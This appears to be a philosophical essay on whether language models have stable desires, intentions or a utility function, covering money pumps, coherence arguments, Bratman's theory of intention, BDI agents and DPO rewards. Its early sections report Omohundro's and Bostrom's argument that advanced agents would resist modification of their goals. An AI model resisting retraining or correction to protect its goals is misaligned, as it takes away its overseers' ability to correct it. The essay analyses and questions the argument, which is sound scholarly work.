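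Finally, a single ranking must apply across tasks. This assumption is stronger than stability over time because the agent must compare outcomes from different activities. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on advanced AI, Omohundro (2009) imagines a machine that wants to play both chess and checkers. Before each action, it has to weigh one game against the other, using a utility function that covers both. A request for a chess move does not usually require a language model to choose between winning the game and writing a good poem. The model's ordinary work may therefore provide no evidence of how it would compare them, or whether it could.

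### Why a utility-based agent would protect its goals

Theorists of advanced AI predict that agents will keep their goals stable. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose a robot's utility is the number of games of chess it will ever win, and it expects to win 1,000. An engineer proposes to make it value checkers as well, after which it would divide its time and win only 600 games of chess. The robot has to judge the proposal by its current utility function, which gives checkers no value, so it has a reason to resist. Omohundro (2013) reaches the same conclusion about a similar robot in *Rational agents have universal drives*.

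In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*. It applies only to *final goals*, which an agent pursues for their own sake. An intelligent agent will constantly change its intermediate goals as it learns more, as the coding agent does when it gives up on one repair and tries another.

Bostrom combines this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. For instance, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on a particular island. Hume's theory supports the thesis, because if no belief motivates by itself, a machine's beliefs alone cannot give it a better goal, however intelligent it becomes. Bostrom adds that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have desires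 strong enough to override them.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which goals an agent could have and leaves open how long the agent keeps them. It allows for a final goal of doing whatever the latest prompt asks. The prediction that goals will stay stable comes from the argument about self-protection, which has exceptions. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and shows this to its rivals so that they believe its threats. Another agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter. Omohundro also suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that advanced agents might often gain by changing their utility functions in ways that help them bargain, cooperate or resist blackmail. In highly competitive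 surroundings, such agents might end up with nearly the same utility function. Because an agent's intelligence would influence these changes, Miller and colleagues see a conflict with the orthogonality thesis.

For language models, a more important limit is how far into the future a goal reaches. The chess robot resists because its utility function counts every game it will ever play. A model that wants only to win the present game loses nothing by writing poetry in the next conversation, so it has no reason to prevent that switch. The argument is stronger in the middle of a game. If the user writes "forget the chess, give me a poem", a model that wanted to win above all else would have a reason to refuse. A model that switches at once either did not want to win or wanted to win only while the user wanted to play.

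Conditional goals like this are awkward to express as a ranking of outcomes. In a LessWrong comment, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) suggests that a conditional goal may involve incomplete preferences. For example, the chess model might prefer a win to a draw while the game is on but have no ranking between a finished game and a finished poem. It would then violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom, and no utility function could represent its preferences.

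### A money pump for an agent that changes with context

Agents with unstable or incomplete preferences might suffer for it. The classic argument of this kind is the *money pump*. Omohundro describes someone who prefers being in Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, spending money on every leg without ending up better off by their own standards. The example is supposed to show that preferences should be transitive.

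An agent whose preferences depend on context can lose money in a similar way. Suppose a model manages a booking for a business trip next month. It has a train ticket and a budget of £100, and each day it can keep its ticket or pay £5 to switch between the train and a flight. On Monday its context is full of deadlines, and it prefers the flight, so it pays £5 to switch. On Tuesday its context is full of expense reports, and it prefers the train, so it pays another £5 to switch back. By Thursday evening, after two more exchanges, it has £80 and the ticket it started with.

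This differs from driving in circles between three cities. The model's preferences on Monday are perfectly coherent, and so are its preferences on Tuesday. It violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms on either day. What it lacks is stability between the two, which the axioms do not require. To conclude that the model is irrational, we therefore need further premises:

- One agent makes all the exchanges.
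- That agent wants to save money in both contexts.
- The options are the same in both contexts, so a flight chosen under pressure is not a different good from a flight chosen at leisure.
- The agent knows that the later exchanges and fees are coming.
- It is irrational to accept a foreseeable loss that brings no gain.

We can predict that the model will change only if we also assume that somebody will offer it such exchanges, that training or competition will remove the weakness, and that the easiest way to remove it is to make the ranking the same in every context.

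The premise about knowledge undermines the money pump. Suppose the model knows on Monday that Tuesday will be the last chance to exchange, and that it will then prefer the train. If it buys the flight on Monday, it will pay to switch back on Tuesday and end up with the train ticket and £90. If it does nothing, it will end up with the train ticket and £100. It prefers the second result on both days, so it keeps the train ticket. An agent can change its preferences every day and still avoid the pump by looking ahead. If the model cannot look ahead because nothing in Monday's context mentions Tuesday's, its loss is due to ignorance rather than a fault in its preferences.

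### The dispute over coherence arguments

Money pumps are part of a larger case for expecting advanced AI to have a utility function. According to Omohundro, expected utility theory shows that an agent must either act as if it maximises expected utility or be open to exploitation. A self-improving machine would look for weaknesses in itself, including ones that no rival had found yet, and fix those that didn't require too many resources. Arguments of this form are now known as *coherence arguments*.

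Critics reply that no theorem establishes Omohundro's claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives a utility function from axioms without any reference to exploitation. Linking the axioms to exploitation requires a separate money-pump argument for each one, and nobody has found one for continuity. The closest argument shows that some agents who violate continuity would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a chance a billion times smaller, which is odd but not a certain loss.

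Completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, is the more important case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) doubts that an agent must be able to compare teaching two more people to read with enabling two more people to live to sixty. It lists incommensurable goods of this sort as one of four main challenges to expected utility theory. Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If a charity were indifferent, it would prefer the literacy option once that option taught a third person to read. If it still cannot choose, its preferences are incomplete.

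Critics argue that a charity with such a gap can avoid being exploited if it never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, the charity might start with a plan to teach three people to read, exchange it for a plan that lets two people live to sixty, and then exchange that for a plan to teach two people to read. Neither exchange goes against its preferences, but the last plan is worse than the first. Under the rule, the charity would refuse the second exchange because it has already turned down teaching three people. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences either, because it does not prefer the last plan to the one it would keep.

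One defence of coherence arguments is that their critics ask too much of the word "theorem". If an agent has complete preferences and never chooses a strategy that is worse than another in some way and better in none, it acts as if it maximises expected utility. The critics accept this result, so the remaining dispute is whether advanced agents will have complete preferences. Another defender finds completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a capable and useful system without it. Someone suggested a market, in which traders with different aims exchange goods only when nobody objects. A further argument, in the critics' favour, is that no real agent has unlimited computation with which to rank every pair of options.

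Whether an agent's preferences are complete also depends on what we mean by a preference. Many economists suppose that a preference is just a disposition to choose. On this reading, any agent that has to choose has complete preferences, so we can attribute them to a language model that must answer "A" or "B" without knowing anything else about it. Most philosophers and decision theorists think a preference is a judgement that explains choices, in which case the model's answer may not reflect a preference.

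The rule about options already turned down could protect the booking model too. We might attribute to the model only the preferences it has in every context. It would then prefer more money to less and have no ranking between the train and the flight. Because it turned down the train with £100 on Monday, under the rule it should refuse the train with £90 on Tuesday and stay with the flight. But unlike the charity, the model would then be acting against a preference, because in Tuesday's context it prefers the train by more than £5. To follow the rule, it also needs a record of what it turned down, which it lacks if each day is a new conversation and the application saves nothing.

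### Whether training would remove the weakness

An agent may keep preferences that expose it to a money pump, because it loses nothing unless someone operates the pump. To do that, an adversary needs to know the agent's preferences and control the goods it wants. Such an adversary might find it easier to lie, and even an agent with perfectly coherent preferences can believe a lie. Developers with limited time may therefore do better to make a system harder to deceive than to make its preferences coherent.

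Successful organisations tolerate inconsistent and changing preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans: Alice puts X above Y above Z, Bob puts Y above Z above X, and Carol puts Z above X above Y. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because its advantages outweigh the occasional cycle. Elected governments also reverse their predecessors' policies, even though each change is disruptive for the country.

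Coherence arguments tend to leave out that post-training rewards a language model for pursuing different goals in different conversations. Post-training should also discourage a booking agent from wasting a customer's money within one task, as long as the raters see the whole task and notice the waste. The model's apparent goals will therefore probably be fairly stable within a task but vary a good deal between tasks. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument that competition removes weaknesses, because changing goals between customers is not a weakness in a product that millions of people use for different purposes.

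### Who loses the money

The money pump argument also requires someone who loses money. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 sought a high price for the folding bike as the seller's agent and a low one as the buyer's. If the two employees had traded the bike back and forth and paid a fee each time, both would have lost money. That would not show that Opus had incoherent preferences about bicycles, because it was acting for two people who wanted different things, as two solicitors from the same firm might.

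The traveller lost the £20 because the booking model served them badly, and their own preferences need not have changed. Monday's instance got the flight it preferred at a price it was willing to pay. If it cared only about the booking as it stood at the end of that conversation, nothing that happened on Tuesday made things worse by its standards. If it cared about the actual journey, Tuesday's exchange did frustrate its preference, but any other agent with different aims might have done the same.

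The model as a whole loses by its own standards only if it wants to save money in every context. But then at least one of its desires is stable, and an observer could find that desire in one context and use it in another. If none of the model's desires last from one context to the next, it has no standard by which the series of exchanges is a loss. A money pump can therefore show that an agent with unstable desires is doing badly only if the agent also has stable ones. It gives us no reason to think that an agent with only unstable desires is impossible.

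Bostrom anticipated part of this difficulty. Software agents might copy themselves and swap memories and skills so freely that it would make little sense to count them by their bodies or personalities. For some purposes, he suggests, we might do better to count "teleological threads", processes that we tell apart by their final values. Counted this way, Monday's and Tuesday's instances of the booking model are two agents that spend the same budget. The money-pump argument cannot settle whether a conversation should count as an agent, because it presupposes a single agent.

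A switch within a single conversation is harder to excuse. Suppose a user asks for a sensible booking that wastes no money, and the model then exchanges the ticket four times because the user's messages alternate between "trip" and "journey". The same instance makes every exchange, with both the fees and the user's instruction in its context. By the standard of the goal it was given, it has wasted £20, and an observer who watched all four exchanges would still not know which ticket it preferred.

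## Different ways a goal can depend on context

Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model recommends the train to one customer on Monday and the coach to another on Tuesday, for the same journey to Leeds. It seems to want a fast journey on Monday and a cheap one on Tuesday. At least six things could explain this change, and some of them would undermine the argument against desires.

### Six explanations of one change

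The assistant may want the same thing on both days but have different beliefs about how to get it. For example, it may want its customers to arrive by noon on both days, but stop recommending the train on Tuesday because it has read that the trains are not running. If so, it should recommend the train again when we give it Monday's timetable. This explanation contradicts Premise 3, which denies that changes in belief explain changes in apparent goals.

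A *conditional desire* is a desire for something only if something else is true, such as wanting an umbrella if it rains. In that example, perhaps only a belief about the weather changes. But sometimes the condition is part of the desire. A guest may want to dance if other people are dancing, and not mind if nobody does. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) treats conditional intentions similarly, so an intention to do something if it rains is fulfilled on a dry day. The assistant might want the fastest journey if an employer is paying and the cheapest if the customer is. We could test this by changing only who pays. We could also tell the assistant that the customer is paying but that the employer may take over the bill. If it has the conditional desire all along, it should suggest a ticket that the customer can upgrade. A single lasting desire would then explain both recommendations,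 contrary to premise 3. But it would explain them only if we could have stated the condition in advance. If we see the assistant recommend the train on Mondays and conclude that it wants the train on Mondays, we are only repeating what we saw.

A third possibility is a standing desire to do what one is asked. A taxi driver who goes to the airport at nine and the hospital at ten wants the same thing both times, which is to take passengers where they ask to go. Each request determines the destination, and unlike someone with a conditional desire, she does not need to have thought of it beforehand. Similarly, the assistant may have had one customer who asked for speed and another who asked for a low price. We can test this explanation by presenting the same words when they are not a request. For example, a customer might ask for a translation of an old email that contains the sentence "Find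 me the cheapest way to Leeds." An assistant that wants to do what its customer asks should translate the sentence and not look up fares. This explanation also contradicts premise 3. A desire to please the user would be a different standing desire, because people are not always pleased to get what they asked for.

The assistant may also have adopted an end for a limited time, as people do when they play a new board game. Before the game, they have no interest in its green cardboard tokens. Then they learn that whoever collects the most green tokens wins, and soon they may worry about a rival's pile. When the game ends, they stop caring about the tokens. Nguyen calls such goals *disposable ends* in *Games and the art of agency*. The assistant might similarly promote the coach because Tuesday's customer is training sales staff and has asked it to play a coach company's representative. Like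 a wish to avoid meat only at lunch, a disposable end can explain what someone does without lasting until the next day, which is a problem for premise 1.

The change may instead be a framing effect. Suppose Monday's prompt says that the train is on time on 95% of days, and Tuesday's says that it is late on 5% of days. A traveller might react differently to the two descriptions, and so might a model. We can test for this by rewording the prompt while keeping the options and the information the same. A framing effect would not count against either premise, and it would support premise 3, because neither a new belief nor a fixed further goal would explain the change.

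Finally, the assistant's answers may have varied at random. A shopper who takes the left of two identical tins this week and the right one next week has not changed preferences, and sampling can likewise change a model's answers without any change in its goals. To check, we repeat each prompt many times. If the assistant recommends the train in six of ten runs with Monday's prompt and four of ten with Tuesday's, chance could easily explain the difference, but it could not easily explain 600 and 400 out of 1,000. Random variation is no evidence against premise 1 or 3, but it can remove the evidence for premise 2, which says that apparent goals change with context.

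| Explanation | Change of prompt that would reveal it | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Same desire, different belief | Give the same facts in both contexts | Counts against premise 3 |
| Conditional desire | Change only the condition, or ask for a plan in case it changes | Counts against premise 3 |
| Standing desire to do what is asked | Turn the request into quoted text | Counts against premise 3 |
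| End adopted for a time | Offer help with winning once the game is over | Counts against premise 1, and against premise 3 if a lasting purpose explains why the agent adopted the end |
| Framing effect | Reword the prompt without changing the options | Counts against neither, and supports premise 3 |
| Random variation | Repeat the prompt unchanged | Counts against neither, but weakens premise 2 |

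With sampling switched off, the model always produces its most probable next token, which makes random variation harder to see. A model that gives the train a probability of 51% will then recommend it nearly every time, and a trivial rewording that lowers the probability to 49% will seem to reverse a firm preference. So we need the probabilities, or many samples, to tell a strong framing effect from a near tie.

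### Wanting to win for an evening

Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of player. An *achievement player* wants to win, either for its own sake or for something like money or honour. A professional poker player, for example, has a temporary interest in a particular hand but a lasting interest in winning. A *striving player* takes up an interest in winning for the sake of the struggle.

Nguyen took up racquetball with a spouse for health and enjoyment, and asks us to imagine that a professional offers free lessons to only one of them. It would be quite reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would spoil a series of evenly matched games, whereas someone with a lasting desire to win should accept. The same person can try wholeheartedly to win every game and still, between games, turn down a chance to win more often.

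Nguyen argues that a striving player has to treat winning as something very like a final end while the game lasts. A player who kept the larger purpose in mind would have a reason to put off winning so that the fun could continue. In Nguyen's example, a friend's ten-year-old son did this at Monopoly. Whenever his father was about to go bankrupt, the boy gave him cash to be able to ruin him again. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has missed something essential about playing games.

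We can use these cases to distinguish a temporary end from a standing desire to do what one is asked. Suppose a user asks a model for an enjoyable game of Werewolf, and halfway through the model sees a move that would win at once but spoil the fun. We would expect it to make the move if it has adopted winning as an end, and to hold back if the request guides it throughout. Between games, we could offer it notes on the user's weaknesses that would let it win every time. If it played to win but declined the notes because they would make the games dull, it would be behaving like Nguyen in the racquetball example.

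One could object that striving players only pretend to want to win. On this view, a player's racing heart doesn't show a real desire, just as a cinemagoer's racing heart doesn't show real fear, since the cinemagoer doesn't run for the exit. In *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"*, Camp (2023) says it is hard to see what could settle this dispute, because both sides agree about how players feel and act. The pretence theory also seems simpler than Nguyen's, which describes a temporary agent nested inside a lasting one. Camp nevertheless urges Nguyen to keep treating the desire to win as real.

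Camp objects that games are not sealed off from the rest of life. Players often worry about each other's feelings as they choose their moves. Camp dislikes Monopoly partly because being able to enjoy ruining other people reveals something about a player's real character. Camp suggests that people may be more like chameleons than like stable selves who pick up and put down different ways of acting. Nguyen replies in *Games Unlike Life* that games are still distinctive because of how they regulate which reasons carry over between the game and ordinary life.

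The pretence theory explains a pretended desire by contrast with the player's lasting desires, which the game leaves unchanged. If a language model has lasting desires, its wish to win at Werewolf may be a pretence that serves them, but then premise 3 is in doubt. If it has no lasting desires, it is unclear what would make its wish to win a pretence rather than a short-lived desire.

### Why Bratman adds intention to belief and desire

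Someone who spends all evening trying to win has also settled on that aim, which suggests that belief and desire may not fully explain what they do. Davidson's early theory explained acting with an intention in terms of a pro attitude and a belief. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out, someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Davidson later accepted that people can have such intentions before they do anything to carry them out.

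The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that intentions are a distinct kind of state from beliefs and desires. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives two reasons why we form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. We may have little time to deliberate when we have to act, and we need to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at later times.

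Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. This intention means he has to work out how to get to the airport. Together with his other intentions, it also rules out some solutions. He can't take an afternoon limousine because he plans to see an old friend then. He could take a taxi or a bus, and he chooses between them based on ordinary desires for speed, convenience and a low price. When the time comes, the intention normally controls what he does.

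Desires don't have to fit together in this way. A person can reasonably want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is only time for one, but it would be irrational to intend both. An intention can also settle a choice between two equally attractive options, as when a traveller picks one of two equally good trains and arranges for a friend to meet it.

People also tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them. Suppose you decide to see a play rather than a piano concert, then find at the theatre that the tickets cost more than you expected. If you reconsidered, you might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans, so it can be reasonable to go in and see the play. Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given one's present beliefs. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the pressure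 to stick to a plan after some of those beliefs have changed.

It isn't obvious how a past decision can have this authority. Bratman justifies the habit of sticking to plans by how well it satisfies our desires in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma for this view. If the justification passes from the habit to each act, then a foolish decision can create a reason to carry it out. If it doesn't, we have good reason to keep a habit that sometimes makes us act irrationally. Some philosophers, including Sinhababu, still hope to explain intention in terms of desire and belief.

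### Software with beliefs, desires and intentions

Computer scientists took up Bratman's theory because programs also have limited time to reason. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for an agent whose existing plans reduce the number of options it has to consider. A *compatibility filter* rejects options that conflict with those plans. A second mechanism lets the agent consider a conflicting option that meets certain conditions, such as offering a large enough benefit. The agent keeps reopening its plans if these conditions are too easy to meet, and misses important changes if they are too hard.

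Programs of this type are called *belief-desire-intention agents*, or BDI agents. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe a loop that such a program repeats. It reads new events, generates options, chooses some, adds them to its store of intentions, and carries out an action if one is due. Then it checks for further events and deletes the goals and intentions it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

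Rao and Georgeff's main example is OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, including one for each arriving aircraft. Another agent worked out the best landing order and kept to it until all the aircraft had landed or it stopped believing the next one could arrive on time. Under standard decision theory, it would recalculate the whole order whenever the wind changed. Rao and Georgeff call this agent's commitment "single-minded", because only a change in its beliefs can make it drop the plan. An "open-minded" agent will also drop a plan when its desires change.

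This design requires a stored record of intentions but may not require one of desires. Rao and Georgeff note that a program could compute its objectives each time it needs them. If such objectives are desires, then desires can guide action without persisting between uses, contrary to premise 1. But "desire" is an engineer's label here, and whether a component really is a desire depends on what it does.

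Language-model agents often don't store beliefs, desires and intentions separately. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) complain that developers increasingly ignore these distinctions when they build agents from machine-learning models. A coding agent's instructions, its information about the project and its plan may all be text in one context. We have to look at how the agent uses each part to find out which ones work as intentions.

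### Is a prompted goal an intention?

The instruction to make the tests pass does several of the things that an intention does. It poses the problem of how to repair the program, and it gives the agent a reason to ignore an untidy but harmless file. The agent stops once the tests pass, which is what we would expect if the goal is an intention, because intentions normally end when they have been carried out. Bratman's intention to fly home was gone on Monday, but that is no reason to doubt that he had desires.

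However, the instruction itself is only text, and a model may refuse it. If there is an intention, it is the state the model enters when it accepts the instruction. That state should also resist reconsideration, which we can test. Suppose the agent plans to use one software library and learns halfway through the task that another is slightly faster. We could compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that has the same files, instructions and information but not the plan. If the fresh copy chooses the faster library and the original keeps to its plan, the earlier decision has influenced the original's choice.

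It might do so only because models tend to continue a text the way it began. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that a model's truthfulness and harmfulness stay constant over a conversation in some contexts and mirror its earlier behaviour in others. To distinguish commitment from mirroring, we could tell the agent that the planned library no longer exists. An agent with an intention should drop that part of the plan and look for another way to make the tests pass, whereas one merely continuing the text might keep calling the missing library.

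Ward and colleagues also propose a direct test of what a model intends. Under this test, a model intended an outcome if it changes its response when that outcome is going to happen anyway. Suppose a user reports having a heart attack and the model tells them to call an ambulance. If we add that an ambulance is already on its way and the model now advises taking aspirin instead, this is evidence that it had intended to get the user to call an ambulance.

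They used multiple-choice questions based on this idea to test whether models intended to be helpful. A model scored a point if it chose a helpful response and then switched to a different helpful response once the first outcome was guaranteed. Because a model could switch by chance, they measured how consistently it switched over many questions. The smallest models scored worst, and GPT-4 and the largest models from several other developers scored close to perfect. This suggests that the models were choosing responses for their effects. But a model with only a short-lived desire to be helpful would do as well as one with an intention, because the test doesn't check whether the model sticks to a plan when a better option appears.

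So "intention" is a good word for the goal of a long task if the model passes the tests of commitment, but it does not replace "desire". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally agree that someone who intends to do something also wants to do it, in the broad sense that trying to do something shows a desire to do it. Calling the goal of a single chess move an intention may add nothing, since the move needs no plan for the future. Bratman's theory also explains why goals can come and go quickly in an agent whose desires are stable, which gives us reason to look for the desires that the intentions serve. A standing desire to do what one is asked is an obvious candidate.

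### Whether people would pass the same tests

People also respond to wording and circumstances in ways that fixed desires don't easily explain. A standard of stability that would imply people have no desires is too strict for language models.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of this group (72%) chose to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

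Even this famous example may partly involve a difference in belief. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel argued that many people take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain option better than it is under the other description. In his experiment, the effect disappeared when the wording said "exactly", but Christina Chick and colleagues reported in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016) that it persisted despite such clarifications. Researchers who reword a prompt for a language model face the same problem, because sentences that seem equivalent to them may give the model different information.

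*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, 1971) reports that a person's preference between two bets can reverse depending on whether they choose between the bets or price them. One bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of 173 students, 127 did this every time they chose the safer bet. This is probably because people attend more to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the size of the prize when they set a price. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino later showed the same pattern with their own money.

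These people still had desires that an observer could rely on. The students wanted more money rather than less, and the people who read about the disease surely preferred fewer deaths. Their choices became unstable when the options were close in value or hard to compare. A more reasonable reading of premise 1 therefore requires only that some desires be stable enough for an observer to rely on in new situations. Requiring every preference to survive every change of wording would be too strict. A language model could fail even the weaker requirement if rewording made it indifferent to whether more people died.

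Philosophers known as *situationists* have argued that circumstances influence people more than character does. They often cite John Darley and Daniel Batson's *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. John Doris concluded in *Lack of Character* (2002) that few people have broad traits such as compassion, and that they instead have much narrower ones, such as being brave at sea in bad weather among friends.

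The main reply is that people can respond consistently to situations as they see them. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda described children at a summer camp whose behaviour followed stable "if–then" patterns. One child might regularly become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when another child teased him, and a second child might do the opposite. An average level of aggression would hide this difference. Darley and Batson also suggested that some of the hurried students were torn between the man in the doorway and the person waiting for them.

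Situationists mostly doubt that people have broad character traits, not that they have desires. A student who hurries past may want very much to be on time. But the reply to situationists is a useful model for premise 1. If a language model reliably wants one thing in one type of context and another in a different type, an observer can learn the pattern and apply it to new contexts of either type. The observer can't apply it to new contexts if it depends on trivial differences in wording that nobody could anticipate.

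### News articles and vlog scripts

A *deployment context* is the task in which a model makes a choice, such as writing a news article or a vlog script. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses whether to feature Germany or Japan, and it usually picks Germany for news articles and Japan for vlog scripts, often enough to rule out chance.

The model's preference between the countries may change with the task. Or the model may always want to write what the user expects, and guess that news editors expect politics while vloggers expect scenery. Both explanations predict the same choices, but on the second, the model's desire is fixed and only its beliefs differ, so premise 3 is false.

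Part of the difficulty is that featuring Germany in a news article is a different outcome from featuring it in a vlog, so someone could consistently prefer Germany for one and Japan for the other. We could instead give the model a choice with the same possible outcomes in both tasks. For example, the article and the vlog script could each end by naming the country that will receive a £1,000 donation to its hospitals. We could also add to both prompts that the user has no preference about which country gets the money.

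If the difference disappears, the model was probably guessing what the user expected. If it remains, the model's preference may have changed, but the model may also have disbelieved the added sentence or followed the usual pattern of such texts. We could then swap the expectations, telling the model that the news editor hopes for Japan and the vlogger for Germany. If the model is following expectations, its choices should reverse. If they don't, that is better evidence that the task changes what it prefers.

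A human travel writer may praise Germany in a newspaper and Japan in a video, but we can also look at where she goes on holiday to find out which she prefers. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because even a user who simply asks which country it prefers may expect a certain kind of answer.

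## Whether one fixed utility function can represent context-dependent goals

A model that picks Germany for news articles and Japan for vlog scripts need not have changed its preference between tasks. One fixed utility function can fit all these choices if the same country in a different kind of text counts as a different outcome. The function assigns 1 to Germany in an article and Japan in a vlog, and 0 to Japan in an article and Germany in a vlog.

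We can describe any language model as maximizing a fixed utility function, however much its apparent goals vary, if we count the context as part of the outcome. We can do the same for a broken calculator, so the existence of such a function is very little evidence that the belief-desire model applies.

### A utility function for any behaviour

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action in every situation it could be in. With sampling switched off, a language model has a deterministic policy, because the same context always leads to the same output. A *history* is a full record of what the agent encountered and what it did. For any deterministic policy π, we can define a utility function over histories:

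U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one π would take at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π is certain to get 1, and no history is worth more than 1, so π maximises U. The proof uses no facts about π. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a version that works one step at a time. Each action earns a reward of 1 if the policy would take it and 0 if not, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the policy exactly.

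The booking model exchanged a ticket four times because the user's messages alternated between "trip" and "journey". Its U gives 1 to the history with four exchanges and £80 left, and 0 to the history in which it keeps the ticket and the £100. By this U, wasting £20 was the best thing the model could have done. A calculator that answers 7 to every sum is also optimal by a U defined in the same way.

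Sampling complicates the construction a little. If a model recommends the train in six runs out of ten and the coach in the other four, a utility function that it always maximises has to rank the two equally, which leaves the six-to-four split unexplained. We can avoid this by counting the random number the software drew as part of the context, because the context then determines the output.

No behaviour could be evidence against U. We also have to know what the model does in a context before we can say what U ranks highest there, so U can't help us predict the model's behaviour.

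*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes someone who takes the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No ranking of the three fruits fits both choices. One ranking can fit both if we replace "apple" with two options, "apple out of three fruits" and "apple out of two", and divide the other fruits in the same way. But each new option is available on only one occasion, so some ranking would fit whatever the person chose on each. Dietrich and List compare explaining choices this way to answering "I preferred one to the other" when asked why you went into teaching rather than banking.

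Step 5 of the argument against applying the belief-desire model to language models is therefore false if "the model applies" means only that some utility function fits the behaviour, but in that sense the model also applies to the calculator.

### What reward training leaves open

Developers often train language models with numerical rewards, which might seem to supply a more meaningful utility function. In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward function*, r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from a *reference model*, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. A number β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the reference model. (It has nothing to do with the β that measured aversion to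 inequality.)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known solution to this problem. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability for the answer, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. High rewards multiply an answer's original probability, and low rewards shrink it. Rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

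r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Someone who has both models and knows β can calculate the first term for every answer. They can't calculate the second term from the models alone, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Adding an arbitrary amount c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x multiplies each answer's weight and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels, so the best policy doesn't change.

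For example, one prompt might ask a model for a news article and another for a vlog script, with the model choosing Germany, Japan or Peru as the subject each time. Setting β to about 1.44 keeps the arithmetic simple, because each extra point of reward then doubles an answer's weight.

| Prompt | Answer | Reference probability | Reward A | Trained probability | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
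| News article | Germany | ¼ | 2 | ½ | 12 |
| News article | Japan | ¼ | 1 | ¼ | 11 |
| News article | Peru | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 10 |
| Vlog script | Germany | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Vlog script | Japan | ¼ | 2 | ½ | 2 |
| Vlog script | Peru | ¼ | 1 | ¼ | 1 |

For the news article, reward A multiplies Germany's ¼ by 4, Japan's ¼ by 2 and Peru's ½ by 1. This gives weights of 1, ½ and ½, which are divided by their total of 2 to get the trained probabilities. Reward B adds 10 points to every news answer, which makes each weight and the total 1,024 times larger, so the trained model is the same.

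But the two rewards rank the outcomes very differently. Reward A gives a vlog about Japan 2 points and an article about Peru 0, while reward B gives the vlog 2 and the article 10. We couldn't determine which ranking is correct from anything the trained model does in response to either prompt.

Some comparisons are the same under both rewards. Germany scores one point higher than Japan for the article, and Japan scores two points higher than Germany for the vlog. Given β and the reference model, we can therefore say that the model's training favoured Japan in vlogs more strongly than it favoured Germany in articles, but not that it favoured vlogs about Japan over articles about Germany.

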